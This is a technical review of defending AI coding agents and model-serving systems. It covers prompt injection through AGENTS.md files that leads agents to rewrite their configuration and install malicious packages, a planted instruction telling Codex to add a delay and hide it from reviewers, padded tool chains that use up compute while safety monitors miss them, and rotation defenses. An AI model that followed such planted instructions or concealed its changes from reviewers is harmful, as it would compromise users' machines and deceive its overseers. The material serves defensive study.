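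On October 22, 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described such a file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. It was disguised as engineering notes and made the agent rewrite its own configuration. The agent then tried to install `function-color`, a known malicious package. Forever Security, which sells protection for such agents, says it stopped the agent before any code ran.

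Forever Security's researchers ran the attacker's file with Codex in an isolated virtual machine, and Codex fetched and ran the malicious package. They reproduced the attack on Claude Code. An attacker who controlled the configuration could run code or obtain the agent's login token. The researchers also built a web page that saved an AGENTS.md file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval. The original file could have reached the customer's machine this way, but David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Forever Security couldn't determine how it got there.

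It is also unclear how many people are exposed. Forever Security says in one place that half of the companies it measured had employees using these assistants, and in another that about half of its customers run one inside the Downloads folder. The second claim is much stronger, and neither sample may be representative of other companies.

Hyrax's *August 2026* (2026) describes another case, a flaw disclosed on July 22 in Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services. Kiro read hidden instructions on a web page and rewrote its MCP settings file, which lists its tool servers. An entry for a local tool server includes the command that starts it, so an attacker who can add an entry can choose a program for the computer to run. The prompt that made GitHub Copilot add a tool server to Claude Code's settings worked in much the same way.

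An agent must never be able to write its own configuration. The configuration determines which programs start, which tools the agent can use and which actions need a person's approval. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent may be able to steer it, so if the agent can write its configuration, the author of a web page it reads may be able to change these settings. The changes would remain after the agent closed the page.

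An instruction to the agent can't enforce this rule, because the attacker's text may override that instruction. Blocking only the agent's file-editing tool isn't enough either. In a test by NVIDIA's security researchers, a malicious Go library checked whether it was running under Codex and, if it was, wrote an AGENTS.md file itself. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and omit the delay from the summary that reviewers read (NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*).

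The restriction has to cover every process in the sandbox. The operator can keep the settings outside the sandbox and mount them read-only, or have another user account own them. The agent should start only in a folder whose instruction files someone has reviewed, and never in Downloads. A vendor could also make its agent ignore instruction files in Downloads and ask a person before changing any settings, so Forever Security seems too generous when it argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents work as designed.

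Files that affect the next run, including scripts that run automatically when someone submits code, need the same protection. Tracekit Box rejects changes to such files unless a person explicitly allows them. Ghosh's list includes GitHub workflows, editor tasks and package-manager settings, but not AGENTS.md, so operators who use it should add that file and any others their agents take instructions from.

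The rule is somewhat inconvenient, because an agent can no longer install a new tool when a developer asks. If a team makes 10 such changes a week and each takes a person five minutes, the team spends 50 minutes a week on them. To test the restriction, someone can ask the agent to add a harmless line to its own settings, then have a package's installation script try the same edit. Both attempts should fail.

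## Keeping the service up under deliberately expensive requests

An attacker who can't run code or steal a key may still be able to make a service too slow or too expensive to use. In a *resource-exhaustion attack*, each request is valid, but the work it causes does the harm. If the operator runs its own GPUs, other customers wait longer or get errors. If the operator pays an outside provider, it gets a large bill, which *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls denial of wallet.

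### Why counting requests isn't enough

A limit on requests per minute counts every request the same, even though the work behind a request depends on how much text the model reads, how much it writes (including reasoning the user never sees), and how many tool calls follow. For a model with 13 billion weights, reading a prompt token takes about 0.08 milliseconds of GPU time, and generating a token takes about 1 millisecond if 16 customers share each pass over the weights. Two customers who each send one request a minute can therefore differ a hundredfold in the GPU time they use.

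| | Clerk | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 60 | 60 |
| Tokens read per request | 500 | 25,000 |
| Tokens generated per request | 100 | 12,000 |
| GPU time per request | 0.14 seconds | 14 seconds |
| GPU time per hour | 8.4 seconds | 14 minutes |

Four such analysts would nearly fill the GPU. At one megabyte of KV cache per token, each of their requests also needs 37 gigabytes of memory, so fewer customers fit in a batch and the real gap is wider. These numbers don't show whether the analyst is attacking the service or summarizing contracts.

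An agent's total input grows faster than its number of calls, because each call normally includes all the earlier tool results. If the first prompt has P tokens, each result adds T tokens and the agent calls the model N times, it sends N·P + T·N(N−1)/2 input tokens. With P at 2,000 and T at 1,000, 10 calls send 65,000 tokens and 40 calls send 860,000. Prefix caching reduces the cost of the repeated text but doesn't eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues priced cached text separately and still found that keeping full tool results raised the average cost of a session by 21 to 36%, compared with dropping or compressing them.

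*ThinkTrap* (2025) describes a search for 20-token prompts that make a model write as much as possible. The researchers sent 10 of these a minute, to stay under ordinary rate limits, to a small model on four old consumer GPUs. Each prompt caused about four minutes of computation. After 80 prompts, or eight minutes, the server ran out of memory and requests began to fail. A production server would last longer. *Chatter Attack* (2026) also found that rate limits help little. On its main measure of an attack's effect, normal traffic scored 2.2 and an attack with no defenses scored 17.4. Per-user rate limits reduced the attack's score only to 16.4, while a cap on reply length reduced it to 6.2.

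### Long tool chains that end in the right answer

A tool server can make an ordinary request use more compute than it needs without the user's knowledge. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, turned the tools in two public benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL, into 185 MCP servers, then changed only the servers' text, keeping the function names and final data the same. Each altered server withheld the data, reported that the procedure was still in progress, and requested another call with a long argument. After a set number of calls, it returned the genuine result. An automated search tried small wording changes and kept those that lengthened the chain of calls while the agent still completed its task.

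The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B, a DeepSeek version of Llama 70B, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Large, Seed 32B and GLM-4.5-Air on 464 queries. Average output per query rose the most for Mistral Large on the BFCL benchmark, from 87 tokens to 57,255, a 658-fold increase. The smallest increase was 66-fold. Energy use rose about 100- to 560-fold. Peak KV cache memory use rose from typically under 1% to between 35 and 74%, and a legitimate workload on the same machine lost 35 to 66% of its throughput. Depending on the model and benchmark, 76 to 96% of queries produced both the long chain and a correct answer. With the unaltered servers, 84 to 100% of answers were correct.

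Two safety models read the full record of each session, and a separate prompt told the agent's own model to stop if its behavior looked suspicious. Each of these checks flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. They are meant to catch harmful or off-task text, but every step in these attacks seemed to belong to the task, and the answer was right. A filter for unnatural wording also missed the attacks because the altered text was as fluent as ordinary tool descriptions.

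Limits on tokens and tool calls didn't stop the attack either, and the agents tended to use up whatever they were allowed. For an operator, a limit that holds a 57,000-token chain to 5,000 still prevents most of the excess token use, though Zhou and colleagues count the result as a weakness. The tests used a simulator with one tool per task and prepared results, so the amplification in a real product could be quite different.

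Approving tool servers in advance doesn't prevent this, because an approved server can start returning padded results later. At providers' list prices, the 69 attack sessions that Zhang and colleagues could price cost $0.82 on average and up to $3.40, while the most expensive of nine honest sessions cost $0.025.

### Background tasks that continue after the caller leaves

The July 2026 revision of MCP formalized long-running tasks, which a client can start and check on later. Shortly before its release, Akamai's *The New MCP Specification* (Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri) warned that an attacker could start a resource-intensive job with one small request and disconnect, leaving the server to finish it. According to SiliconANGLE, Akamai calls this "hit-and-run" task abuse. The warning is based on the protocol's design and cites no real attack, and Akamai sells protection for such services, but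 the mechanism is simple enough to take seriously.

Canceling a job when its client disconnects would defeat the purpose of background tasks. Zavodchik and colleagues recommend quotas, which should count running jobs as well as requests. A user limited to one request a minute can still keep ten jobs running if each job takes ten minutes. An operator could set the quota at the number of simultaneous jobs that 99% of users stay within during a normal week, and limit how long each job can run. People who submit a large batch overnight will exceed the quota, so the server should queue their extra jobs instead of rejecting them.

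### Budgets for tokens and time

A budget limits the total a user or task may consume across all requests. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) enforce one at a gateway the agent can't bypass. Before each model call, the gateway counts the input tokens, adds the most output tokens it allows, and reserves the total. After the call, it deducts the tokens actually used and releases the rest. Without the reservation, several simultaneous calls could each pass the check and together exceed the budget. Retrying or renaming a subtask doesn't renew its budget.

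To set the budget, the operator records how much honest tasks need. A task needs more than it uses, because the budget also has to fit the reservation for its last call. A task that has used 30,000 tokens and then makes a call that could use 8,000 needs 38,000, even if the reply is short. In simplified form, Chen and colleagues sort the recorded needs and take a high value, such as the 95th of 99. They treat a failed task's need as infinite, so that runs that stopped early don't make the budget too small. With the 95th value, about one honest task in 20 would still exceed the budget, so operators should add a margin.

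The researchers tested the whole system on customer-service and similar tasks. With Qwen3.8-Flash and no attack, the system left the success rate at 76% and raised token use by 0.2%. When a tool returned 512 kilobytes of padding, the system cut token use per task from about 913,000 to 211,000. It saved only 5% of tokens against repeated false errors, because such errors add little text.

Budgets that an operator bases on shorter tasks do the most harm to rare, long ones, such as moving a large codebase to a new library. Each type of task should have its own budget, and a person should be able to extend it. A per-user budget should weight output tokens more heavily than input tokens, by a factor of about 12 for the model in the example above. It can start somewhat above what a typical heavy user consumes in their busiest hour. Tasks also need a time limit, because a task stuck on a slow tool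 uses no tokens and so won't reach its budget.

### Limits on call depth

A *call-depth limit* caps how many tool calls an agent may make in a row. It is easy to set too low. Zhang and colleagues tried a medium setting of five consecutive rounds of tool calls, which interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. When they applied the depth limit only if the agent's history was growing abnormally, none of the 60 workflows was interrupted, and the combined limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks.

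A separate limit on growth caught 40 of the 41 first. It stops an agent whose prompt grows by more than 10,000 tokens between calls, or by more than 2,000 tokens and three times the length of the first prompt. Only 2 of 1,050 honest runs triggered it, but agents that open long documents would trigger it more often. A patient attacker can stay just below it, so the depth limit is still a useful backstop. The depth limit should be above the longest chain that the operator's own workflows normally complete.

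Few tool servers have any of these limits. The researchers read the full code of 95 public MCP repositories and found a safeguard in 17, only one of which limited cost. The maintainers of MCP's Python library replied that the host application should control what goes back into the model. Operators should therefore build the limits into the host or the gateway.

### Fair scheduling

By default, vLLM and SGLang serve requests in order of arrival, according to *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026). A few long requests can then delay everyone behind them. A fairer scheduler lets each request generate a fixed number of tokens, say 1,024, and then moves it to the back of the queue. *ThinkTrap* reports that this kept a server usable when one user attacked it, but legitimate requests for long reasoning became noticeably slower. The researchers warn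 that many attackers at once could still congest the queue.

The operator can set the number of tokens per turn so that about 95% of normal replies finish in one turn. A 12,000-token proof would then need 12 turns. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes another option, which is to interrupt whichever request uses the most memory. Honest users with long documents then have to wait while the server recomputes their work.

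Sharing a server fairly between requests isn't enough for agents, because small delays add up over dozens of calls. Lee and colleagues compare how long an agent's model calls take on the shared server with how long they would take alone, and give priority to agents that have fallen behind their fair share. This cut 99th-percentile delays by 44% on average, with throughput between 92 and 127% of the comparison system's. An agent that starts many subagents doesn't get a larger share. However, the tests used honest traffic, and an attacker with 50 accounts could still claim 50 shares unless the operator groups accounts by paying customer.

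### Admission control

*Admission control* refuses work the server can't finish in time. *Cap-and-Track* (Novotny, Szeto et al., 2026) describes how Meta does this for jobs that analyze posts and live video. In a replay of traffic without a cap, the GPUs stayed busy but no requests finished before their deadlines. A fixed limit on the request rate didn't solve this, because the right limit changes with the length of requests and the number of replicas.

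Meta instead caps the number of requests in progress on each replica. A request that needs more computation occupies its place for longer, so the server doesn't have to predict its length. The cap is 140 for a batch of 128, which leaves a few requests waiting to fill openings in the batch. The server immediately refuses requests over the cap, and they return to a queue outside it. Every 15 seconds, the dispatcher raises its sending rate by 3% if servers refused no more than 2% of attempts, and otherwise lowers it.

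The operator increases the load until throughput stops rising, then sets the cap slightly above that point. Setting the cap two to four times higher changed useful throughput by at most 2.4% but raised latency two- to fourfold. vLLM has had a similar limit since version 0.29, but it is off by default. Meta's system needed 43% fewer GPUs for one workload than the system it replaced. Low-priority jobs waited longer, and over one month only 69 to 83% of those in the two lowest priority groups finished on time. Chat users would not wait as long as Meta's background jobs can, so an interactive service needs more spare capacity.

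A cap on the whole replica doesn't stop an attacker from taking every slot. With 140 slots, a limit of 35 per customer would leave 105 for the others, but a busy customer couldn't use idle slots at night. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) found that when a server has to drop work, dropping the most resource-intensive requests first preserved more useful work than dropping requests evenly. That policy harms customers with legitimate long jobs, so they should have reserved capacity or a separate queue.

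### Circuit breakers and spending caps

A *circuit breaker* stops further calls once errors or costs pass a threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested one set at $0.10 per session, four times the cost of their most expensive legitimate session. Of the 69 attack sessions, 51 exceeded that amount. The breaker acts between calls, so the last call can push the total over the threshold. In traces built to evade the other limits, the total never exceeded $0.105. Checking all of their limits took about 4 microseconds per call.

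Longer legitimate tasks often cost more than $0.10. In a separate test of 24 workflows, the fixed cap stopped nine, each with nine of its ten steps already done. A schedule that released up to $0.16 after verified progress let 22 finish, compared with 13 under the fixed cap. Because the schedule also allowed more spending, the test doesn't show that checking progress helped. Operators should base this threshold on the cost of their longest successful tasks and send an alert well before the breaker trips. A company-wide monthly cap needs a separate limit for each application; otherwise, one attacked agent can use up the allowance and stop all the others.

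### When an attacker triggers the defense

An attacker can sometimes cause an outage by making a limit apply to honest users. If the operator locks an account for 15 minutes after five failed logins, an attacker who knows the account names can keep 1,000 accounts locked with 20,000 bad logins an hour, fewer than six a second. Slowing the source of the failures is safer than locking the account, although blocking an internet address can shut out a whole office. *Chatter Attack* reports that blocking one address lowered the attack's score to 7.4, but the score was 19.3 when the attacker changed addresses.

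Task budgets have the same problem, because padded tool results can exhaust the budget of an honest task. In tests by Chen and colleagues, 21 to 31% of tasks under attack succeeded without a way to recover, compared with 55 to 64% with one. To recover, their gateway uses a separate allowance that can't be refilled, and resumes the interrupted step from verified records, leaving out the suspect text. It also limits the number of recovery attempts, because an attacker could otherwise trigger them repeatedly.

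Safety checks can also become bottlenecks. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when an attacker slowed a model-based check, blocking every action whose check timed out reduced completed tasks from 5 of 10 to 3. Allowing those actions instead meant they ran without review.

Timeouts are a poor reason to throttle traffic. An early version of Meta's dispatcher slowed down whenever requests timed out, and a burst of network delays then left GPUs underused while work waited. Novotny and colleagues now slow it only in response to explicit refusals for lack of capacity, and hold the sending rate steady during restarts. Time limits on tasks can also stop harmless work, because an attacker who slows the server makes everyone's tasks run late. Measuring GPU time as well as clock time helps identify the tasks responsible.

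Forced restarts can do the most damage. Meta's replicas take a median of 136 to 159 seconds to load a model and start serving. An attacker who finds a request that crashes a replica, or makes it fail a health check, could keep ten replicas down by sending it about every 15 seconds. For LMSYS's very large model, which takes nearly nine minutes to start, one request every 54 seconds would be enough. Automatic retries make this worse by passing the same request to the next replica. The gateway should record which requests were in progress when a replica failed, and hold back any that appear in two failures. A busy replica should refuse new work without failing its health check, and the orchestration layer should limit how many replicas it restarts at once, counting those already out for planned rotation.

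To test these defenses, the operator can send long requests from one test account until it reaches its limits, while a second account sends short ones. Only the first account should get refusals, the second account's waiting time should stay close to normal, and no replica should restart.

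## Rotating and reconfiguring servers, and which attacks this stops

The defenses so far keep attackers out of a server or limit what they can do inside it. Moving-target defense is for cases where an attacker gets in anyway and nobody notices. The operator keeps replacing or changing the servers so that the attacker's access stops working and their knowledge of the system goes out of date.

### Where the idea came from and what can move

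*Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea behind moving-target defense to the 1970s, when engineers who wanted reliable software had separate teams write the same program so that the same mistake was unlikely to appear in every version. In 2009, a US government research program promoted moving-target defense as a security strategy, and the field grew quickly after that.

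Its most successful form, *address space layout randomization* (ASLR), is a little older. ASLR puts a program's code and data at different memory addresses each time the program starts, so an exploit that relies on fixed addresses fails. It came to Linux in 2000, and all the major operating systems now use it.

An operator who serves models can move seven things.

| What moves | Example in model serving | What an attacker loses | What an attacker keeps |
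|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Kubernetes deletes a replica's pod and starts another from the same image | Programs running in the old pod | Any flaw in the image, and anything already stolen |
| Network address | The new pod gets a new internal address | A list of internal addresses | The service's public name |
| Credentials | The credential service issues new tokens and revokes the old ones | Stolen tokens | Access that doesn't depend on those tokens |
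| Software version | The operator alternates between vLLM and SGLang | An exploit that works on only one of them | Flaws that both share |
| Memory layout | The operating system picks new addresses at each start | Knowledge of where code and data are | Attacks that don't need addresses |
| Route | The gateway picks a replica at random for each request | Control over which replica answers | Access to the replicas as a group |
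| Model | The gateway alternates between models | Prompts tuned to one model | Prompts that work on several |

*Resource versus Responsiveness* (2026) describes a design that gives every protected machine a new virtual address every 60 seconds. Open connections keep using the old address, and the controller retires it only when nothing uses it any more. Users therefore don't notice the change, but it also doesn't cut off an intruder who already has a connection open.

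### The Adaptive Defense Agent

Sheriff, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ADA*, apply moving-target defense to AI servers on Kubernetes. Their Adaptive Defense Agent, or ADA, is built around a *controller*, a program that watches the cluster and changes it through Kubernetes' own control interface. It replaces pods on a timer:

1. The operator attaches a policy to a group of pods, such as those running NIM, NVIDIA's packaged inference servers. A setting called rotationInterval says how long each pod may live.
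2. The controller compares each pod's age with that limit.
3. When a pod is too old, the controller starts a rolling update, in which Kubernetes replaces the old pods with new ones from the original image.
4. The new pod has a new internal address, empty memory and fresh temporary storage. Attached storage volumes and configuration files stay as they were unless another policy changes them.

An alarm can also trigger a change. Sheriff and colleagues give a sample policy for NIM pods whose triggers are an alert named "high_gpu_usage" and a report that a pod has broken the rule against using the host's folders. The controller then switches the pod to an image labeled "secure-nim:latest", sets its number of GPUs to zero, requests half a processor core and 256 megabytes of memory, and sets a variable that puts the server in a "secure" mode. Sheriff and colleagues say this keeps the service available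 in a restricted form.

Removing the GPUs would more likely take the service down, because a server built to run a large model on GPUs can't do much without them. High GPU use is also normal for a busy inference server, so an attacker could trigger the removal by sending a few long prompts. A better alarm for a hidden cryptocurrency miner would be heavy GPU use when no requests are in progress. The "latest" label is also a mistake, because it leaves the image unpinned. The paper describes the processor and memory figures as limits, but the policy sets them as Kubernetes requests, which guarantee a minimum without setting a maximum.

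Sheriff and colleagues propose four measurements: how long it takes to evict an intruder, how much harder the attacker has to work, how rotation affects uptime and latency, and how many resources it uses. They report no experiments and leave modeling attackers' dwell time to future work. One of the four authors, Zsolt Nemeth, works for R6 Security. The threat-detection project Falco describes R6's flagship product, Phoenix, as moving-target defense for Kubernetes. R6 promotes the approach for NIM servers in *How Adaptive AI Microcontainers Outmaneuver Modern Cybersecurity Threats in AI Workloads* and announced an open-source release of Phoenix in *The Moving Target*. The design may still be sound, but the claims for it rest on reasoning alone, so that reasoning needs checking.

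The paper has a table of five attacks and the defense ADA offers against each. The last column below is an assessment of what each defense would probably achieve.

| Attack | ADA's defense | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model exfiltration | Splitting the model across machines, and randomizing memory layouts | An intruder on one machine gets only part of the weights from its memory. Neither measure protects a complete copy of the weights on disk. |
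| Pod escalation | Short-lived pods | Removes an intruder who is confined to the pod, but not one who has escaped to the node. |
| Data poisoning | AI-based input checks, and re-randomized containers | The checks may catch some bad data. A new container reads the same data as the old one. |
| Lateral movement | Changing network rules, and rotating *namespaces*, the named divisions of a cluster | Strict network rules help whether or not they change. New names delay an intruder only until the next lookup. |
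| Prompt injection and replay | A changed runtime environment for each session | New session credentials can stop someone from replaying an old request. Injected text works just as well in the new environment. |

Rotation interrupts a thief who is copying a model's weights, but every replica of the model holds the same weights. If the pod disappears after the thief has copied 60 of 140 gigabytes, the thief can copy the other 80 from the next replica.

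The table's entry for prompt injection is its weakest. In the online shop, the planted instruction is in the customer's notes, so a new agent runtime reads it just as the old one did. Sheriff and colleagues also suggest keeping an agent's memory on encrypted volumes whose keys change every cycle. But the agent has to decrypt that memory to use it, and that decrypts any planted instruction stored there too.

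Rotation doesn't help with a poisoned image either, because each new pod reinstalls whatever the attacker put there. Sheriff and colleagues rely on signing and scanning images to prevent this, and those measures work just as well without rotation.

The paper also says that rotation makes credentials stolen from a pod useless, but this is true only of credentials tied to that pod. If the operator gives every new pod the same provider key, a thief can keep using it, so the operator has to revoke credentials whenever a pod is replaced.

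### When the intruder comes back

An intruder who has escaped from a pod to its node keeps that access when the pod is deleted, and the replacement pod may start on the same compromised node. *Don't Wait to be Breached!* (Torkura, Meinel and Kratzke, 2019) describes a system that replaces the nodes themselves. The system adds a new virtual machine to the cluster, removes an old one, and repeats this until it has replaced them all. It picks which old machine to remove at random, because an attacker could predict a fixed order.

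Torkura and colleagues acknowledge that the new machines have the same flaws as the old ones, so an attacker who has scripted the break-in may lose access within minutes but regain it within seconds. Sheriff and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in ADA. They add that fast rotation can remove an intruder before anyone detects the intrusion, which also destroys evidence.

Rotation is most useful when the intruder can't repeat the break-in, for example because the operator has since closed the port or the password the attacker used has expired. If the operator has just patched the flaw, the upgrade will usually have replaced the pods already. Scheduled rotation adds protection between upgrades, against intruders nobody knows about.

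If the new server has the same flaw, the benefit of replacing a server depends on how long the attacker needs to break in again. If the operator replaces the server every hour, an attacker who needs 30 seconds still controls it more than 99% of the time, while one who needs 50 minutes controls it for only 10 minutes of each hour.

Operators can test rotation by leaving a harmless program, a marker file and a copied test token on a replica and waiting for the replica to be replaced. Afterward, the program and file should be gone and the token should no longer work. Repeating the test with a file on each attached volume and another on the node shows where an intruder's files would survive.

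### What moving adds against a break-in

Moving-target defense can also make the break-in itself harder, and *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) calculates by how much. In its model, the defender uses a random secret key to alter the server, for example by choosing its memory layout. The attacker knows of a flaw but needs all or part of the key to exploit it. The paper compares a key that stays the same with one that changes while the server runs. The model covers only the break-in, so it leaves out the benefit of removing an intruder who has already succeeded.

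Some attacks circumvent a key change because they don't depend on anything the key alters. The pickle flaws in vLLM and SGLang are an example, because a malicious pickle works with any memory layout. The malicious chat templates and most other code-execution flaws found in SGLang this year also work regardless of the key.

In a **deputy attack**, the attacker gets the system to apply the secret transformation to the attack. Changing the key doesn't help here either, because the system always knows the current one. A close parallel in model serving is a gateway that forwards requests to replicas with secret, changing addresses. The attacker sends the exploit to the gateway's public name, and the gateway delivers it to the right address. A secret broker can create the same problem, since an intruder who sends requests through it always gets the current key.

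**Brute force.** If a key or port number changes after every guess, an attacker can no longer rule out the values already tried, but this at most doubles the average number of guesses needed. Suppose an operator hides an administrative page on one of 65,535 ports. A scanner that tries 1,000 ports per second takes an average of 33 seconds to find the page if the port is fixed, and 66 seconds if it changes after every guess.

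Evans and colleagues cite an attack on a web server with 32-bit memory randomization that took about 216 seconds. Constant re-randomization would have stretched that to about seven minutes. Attackers can also place 127 do-nothing instructions before the attack code, so that jumping to any of up to 128 addresses works and one guess covers many randomization keys.

In a **probing** attack, the attacker first gets the server to leak part of the secret, then uses it. The vLLM image attack worked this way, starting with a leaked memory address. Evans and colleagues point out that an attacker can automate the second step, so the gap between leak and attack is about two network round trips. Ibrahim and colleagues measured 78 milliseconds per round trip. At that speed, the server would need a new memory layout within 0.16 seconds to stop the attack, and a large model takes far longer than that to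 load.

Random routing may help more here. With ten replicas, the attacker's second request has only a one-in-ten chance of reaching the replica that leaked its address. A request that reaches any other replica will probably crash it, which someone should notice. But a gateway that keeps each customer on one replica to reuse the KV cache removes this protection.

In an **incremental attack**, the attacker learns the secret piece by piece and needs every piece before the key changes. Rotating and reconfiguring servers helps most against these attacks. Evans and colleagues use a four-byte key that the attacker can discover one byte at a time, with at most 256 guesses per byte, so finding a key that never changes takes at most 1,024 guesses.

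If the key changes after every m probes, the chance of success in one period is P(m), and the chance of at least one success in j periods is 1 − (1 − P(m))^j. For the values of m in the table, P(m) is the number of ways to choose 4 probes out of m, divided by 256⁴. The last column assumes 100 probes per second.

| Key changes after | Chance of success within 1,024 probes | Time until the attacker has a 90% chance |
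|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 7 seconds |
| 100 probes | 0.9% | 42 minutes |
| 50 probes | 0.1% | 6 hours |
| 25 probes | 0.01% | 2.3 days |
| 4 probes | 0.000006% | 12.5 years |

Evans and colleagues consider a change every 50 or 100 probes ineffective, because a persistent attacker soon gets through. Much faster changes are sometimes practical. Two of these researchers helped build a system that changed a running program's instruction encoding every 100 milliseconds, with an average slowdown of 14%. An attacker sending 100 probes per second would get 10 probes between changes and would need about 55 days to have a 90% chance of getting through.

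Inference-server attacks that fit this case are harder to find. Rotation doesn't stop Song and colleagues' attack, which steals a system prompt one token at a time, because the new replica soon caches the same prompt and the attacker continues from the last token recovered.

Rotating servers is better suited to countering an intrusion through several layers of a network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through AISI's test network took 15.4 hours. If the operator replaced the compromised machines every hour, the intruder would repeatedly lose programs and open connections, but would keep the map of the network and any passwords that still worked. None of the work described here has measured how much this would slow an AI agent's attack, and doing so would be a useful experiment.

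Evans and colleagues also describe *N-variant systems*, which don't depend on a secret. The defender sends every request to two versions of a server and treats any difference in their behavior as a possible attack. The versions are built so that an attack of a given type can't work on both. Running a language model this way would take about twice as many GPUs. The two versions would also have to produce identical text, which different inference servers often don't.

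### Alternating between different servers

One way to address flaws that every fresh copy shares is to make the copies different. *The INSuRE Project* (2017) reports that a team of three students at the University of Texas at Dallas tried this with a system that switched between two web servers, Apache and Nginx, at random intervals of 15 to 60 seconds. Under simulated attack, a WordPress site ran normally 76% of the time with switching and 13% without it, and was down 10% of the time with switching and 80% without it. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, and switching wouldn't have stopped an attack on a flaw in WordPress itself because both servers ran the same WordPress site.

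Torkura and colleagues went further and automatically translated parts of an application into other programming languages. They changed three of the four services in a demonstration program for a veterinary clinic. After translation, a scanner found 24 possible flaws in the gateway's application code, down from 94, and 6 in its container image, down from 696. But it found more in the container images of two other services. They say the gateway improved because the new version has less code. An operator could get that benefit by switching once, and would lose it by switching back to the original.

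An operator could alternate between vLLM and SGLang in the same way. An attacker who can exploit only SGLang would then have to wait until it is running, which would take at most a day if the operator switches daily. But alternating would also give an opening to an attacker who can exploit only vLLM, which running SGLang alone would not. The two servers have also shared flaws, such as ShadowMQ, and both can use the same attention libraries.

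Running two servers also means testing two sets of updates. The earlier estimate was 44 hours for 11 SGLang releases, so testing a similar number of vLLM releases would bring the total to 88 hours.

It seems more useful to keep a second inference server tested and ready, and to switch only when the first has a serious unpatched flaw. When a flaw in an SGLang feature went unpatched for 27 days this spring, operators who depended on that feature could have run vLLM during that time, if it supported their model.

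### Whether an attacker can tell which server is running

Alternating servers hinders an attacker most when they can't tell which one is active. Changing the network address doesn't hide which one is active, because the attacker can still identify the inference server from rounding differences in the model's replies.

Wimbauer and colleagues attribute those differences to the order in which each server does its arithmetic, which also varies with the attention library and the GPU. They asked one model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability it gave to "yes" ranged from 38% to 56% across three combinations of software and hardware, which is enough to change the answer when randomness is off.

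Their method uses four kinds of prompts, each aimed at a different part of the server's work. The model has to recall a rare string of characters, answer yes or no, find a number in a long text, or repeat a sentence many times. The researchers collected replies from 30 combinations of four inference servers, six attention methods and three types of GPU, then trained a classifier to recognize each component.

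With randomness off, an attacker could identify all three components (the inference server, attention method and GPU) perfectly with as few as 113 prompts. With randomness on, average accuracy was 46 to 71% for the attention method, where guessing would give 17%, and 58 to 78% for the GPU, where it would give 33%. The method did much worse when the attacker had trained the classifier at the wrong *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness, with accuracy for the inference server falling to between 38 and 49%. But many operators leave the temperature at its default, and an attacker can estimate it by repeating a prompt.

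Wimbauer and colleagues suggest limiting the number and length of prompts, but note that an attacker can get around this with several accounts. Identifying only the inference server takes about ten prompts, which almost any limit would allow. Adding noise to the model would hide the differences, but would also change some answers.

Changing a server's internal address does little to hide it from attackers. An outside attacker reaches the service through its public name and doesn't need the internal address. An intruder on the internal network does need it, but can scan for the new one. If the operator alternates between vLLM and SGLang, either attacker can send a few prompts to identify which is running, then choose a matching exploit. Replicas of both behind random routing are harder to identify because consecutive replies may come from different servers, but an attacker with exploits for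 both can try each.

Response times can also reveal which version is active. In *ε-Indistinguishability in Moving Target Defense*, Sengupta and Chowdhary (2026) measured this on Amazon's cloud from a machine in the same region as the target. They first rotated a small service among four versions of Python. Version 3.11 took about a third of a millisecond longer than the others, so an attacker could recognize it and would be uncertain only among the other three.

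Combining three web servers, three versions of Python and three databases gave 27 configurations. An attacker who could detect timing differences of 1.9 milliseconds could narrow these to nine, and one who could detect differences of 0.1 milliseconds could narrow them to three. The databases were the easiest to recognize. The Python versions stayed hidden because every request waited about 8 milliseconds for the database, which masked the timing difference between versions.

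Rotation limits how long an attacker can measure one configuration, but it only helps if it happens before the attacker has enough measurements. If single measurements vary by σ, averaging n of them can reveal differences of roughly σ/√n. In the Python test σ was about 1.3 milliseconds, so 14 requests reduce the error to the size of the timing gap, and the test's 500 requests make the gap easy to see. At ten requests per second, sending 500 takes 50 seconds. Random delays don't help here, just as they don't help with cached prompts.

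Before deploying several versions of a server, an operator should measure how different they look from outside. A version with a distinctive response time adds little uncertainty for an attacker, although it may still block an exploit written for another version.

### Switching between models

Switching between models is a separate, earlier idea, meant to protect a model's decisions rather than the server it runs on. Researchers developed it for classifiers, such as programs that label images or detect malware. An attacker can often make small changes to an image or file until the classifier gets it wrong, then reuse the altered version as long as the classifier stays the same.

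*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) replaces a single model with a group of models, and swaps in a new group after a set number of queries. To build a group, it makes several copies of a trained model, slightly alters each copy's weights, and retrains each on differently transformed data. It also trains some copies to resist manipulated inputs. A detector sends unusual inputs to those copies and ordinary ones to the rest, and the system uses the most confident copy's answer. On two standard image collections, it resisted four kinds of attack better than a single hardened model and maintained its accuracy on normal images.

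Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested four defenses of this type and found them much weaker. Their attacker could see only whether the detector classified a file as malicious, and didn't know that it used several models. The attacker trained four different models to imitate the detector and kept only the disguised malware that evaded most of them. Against the weakest defenses, this malware evaded detection up to 96% of the time on two collections of Android apps, and up to 42% on a Windows collection where the attacker could make fewer changes.

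For three of the four defenses, a file that got through once got through in all 100 repeat attempts. These defenses had changed their models, but the changes didn't alter the answer as they were meant to. The fourth, StratDef, did better, but files that had beaten it once still got through again 53 to 95% of the time on average. The Morphence version that Rashid and Such tested lacked the detector for unusual inputs, so their results don't show how well Morphence-2.0 would do.

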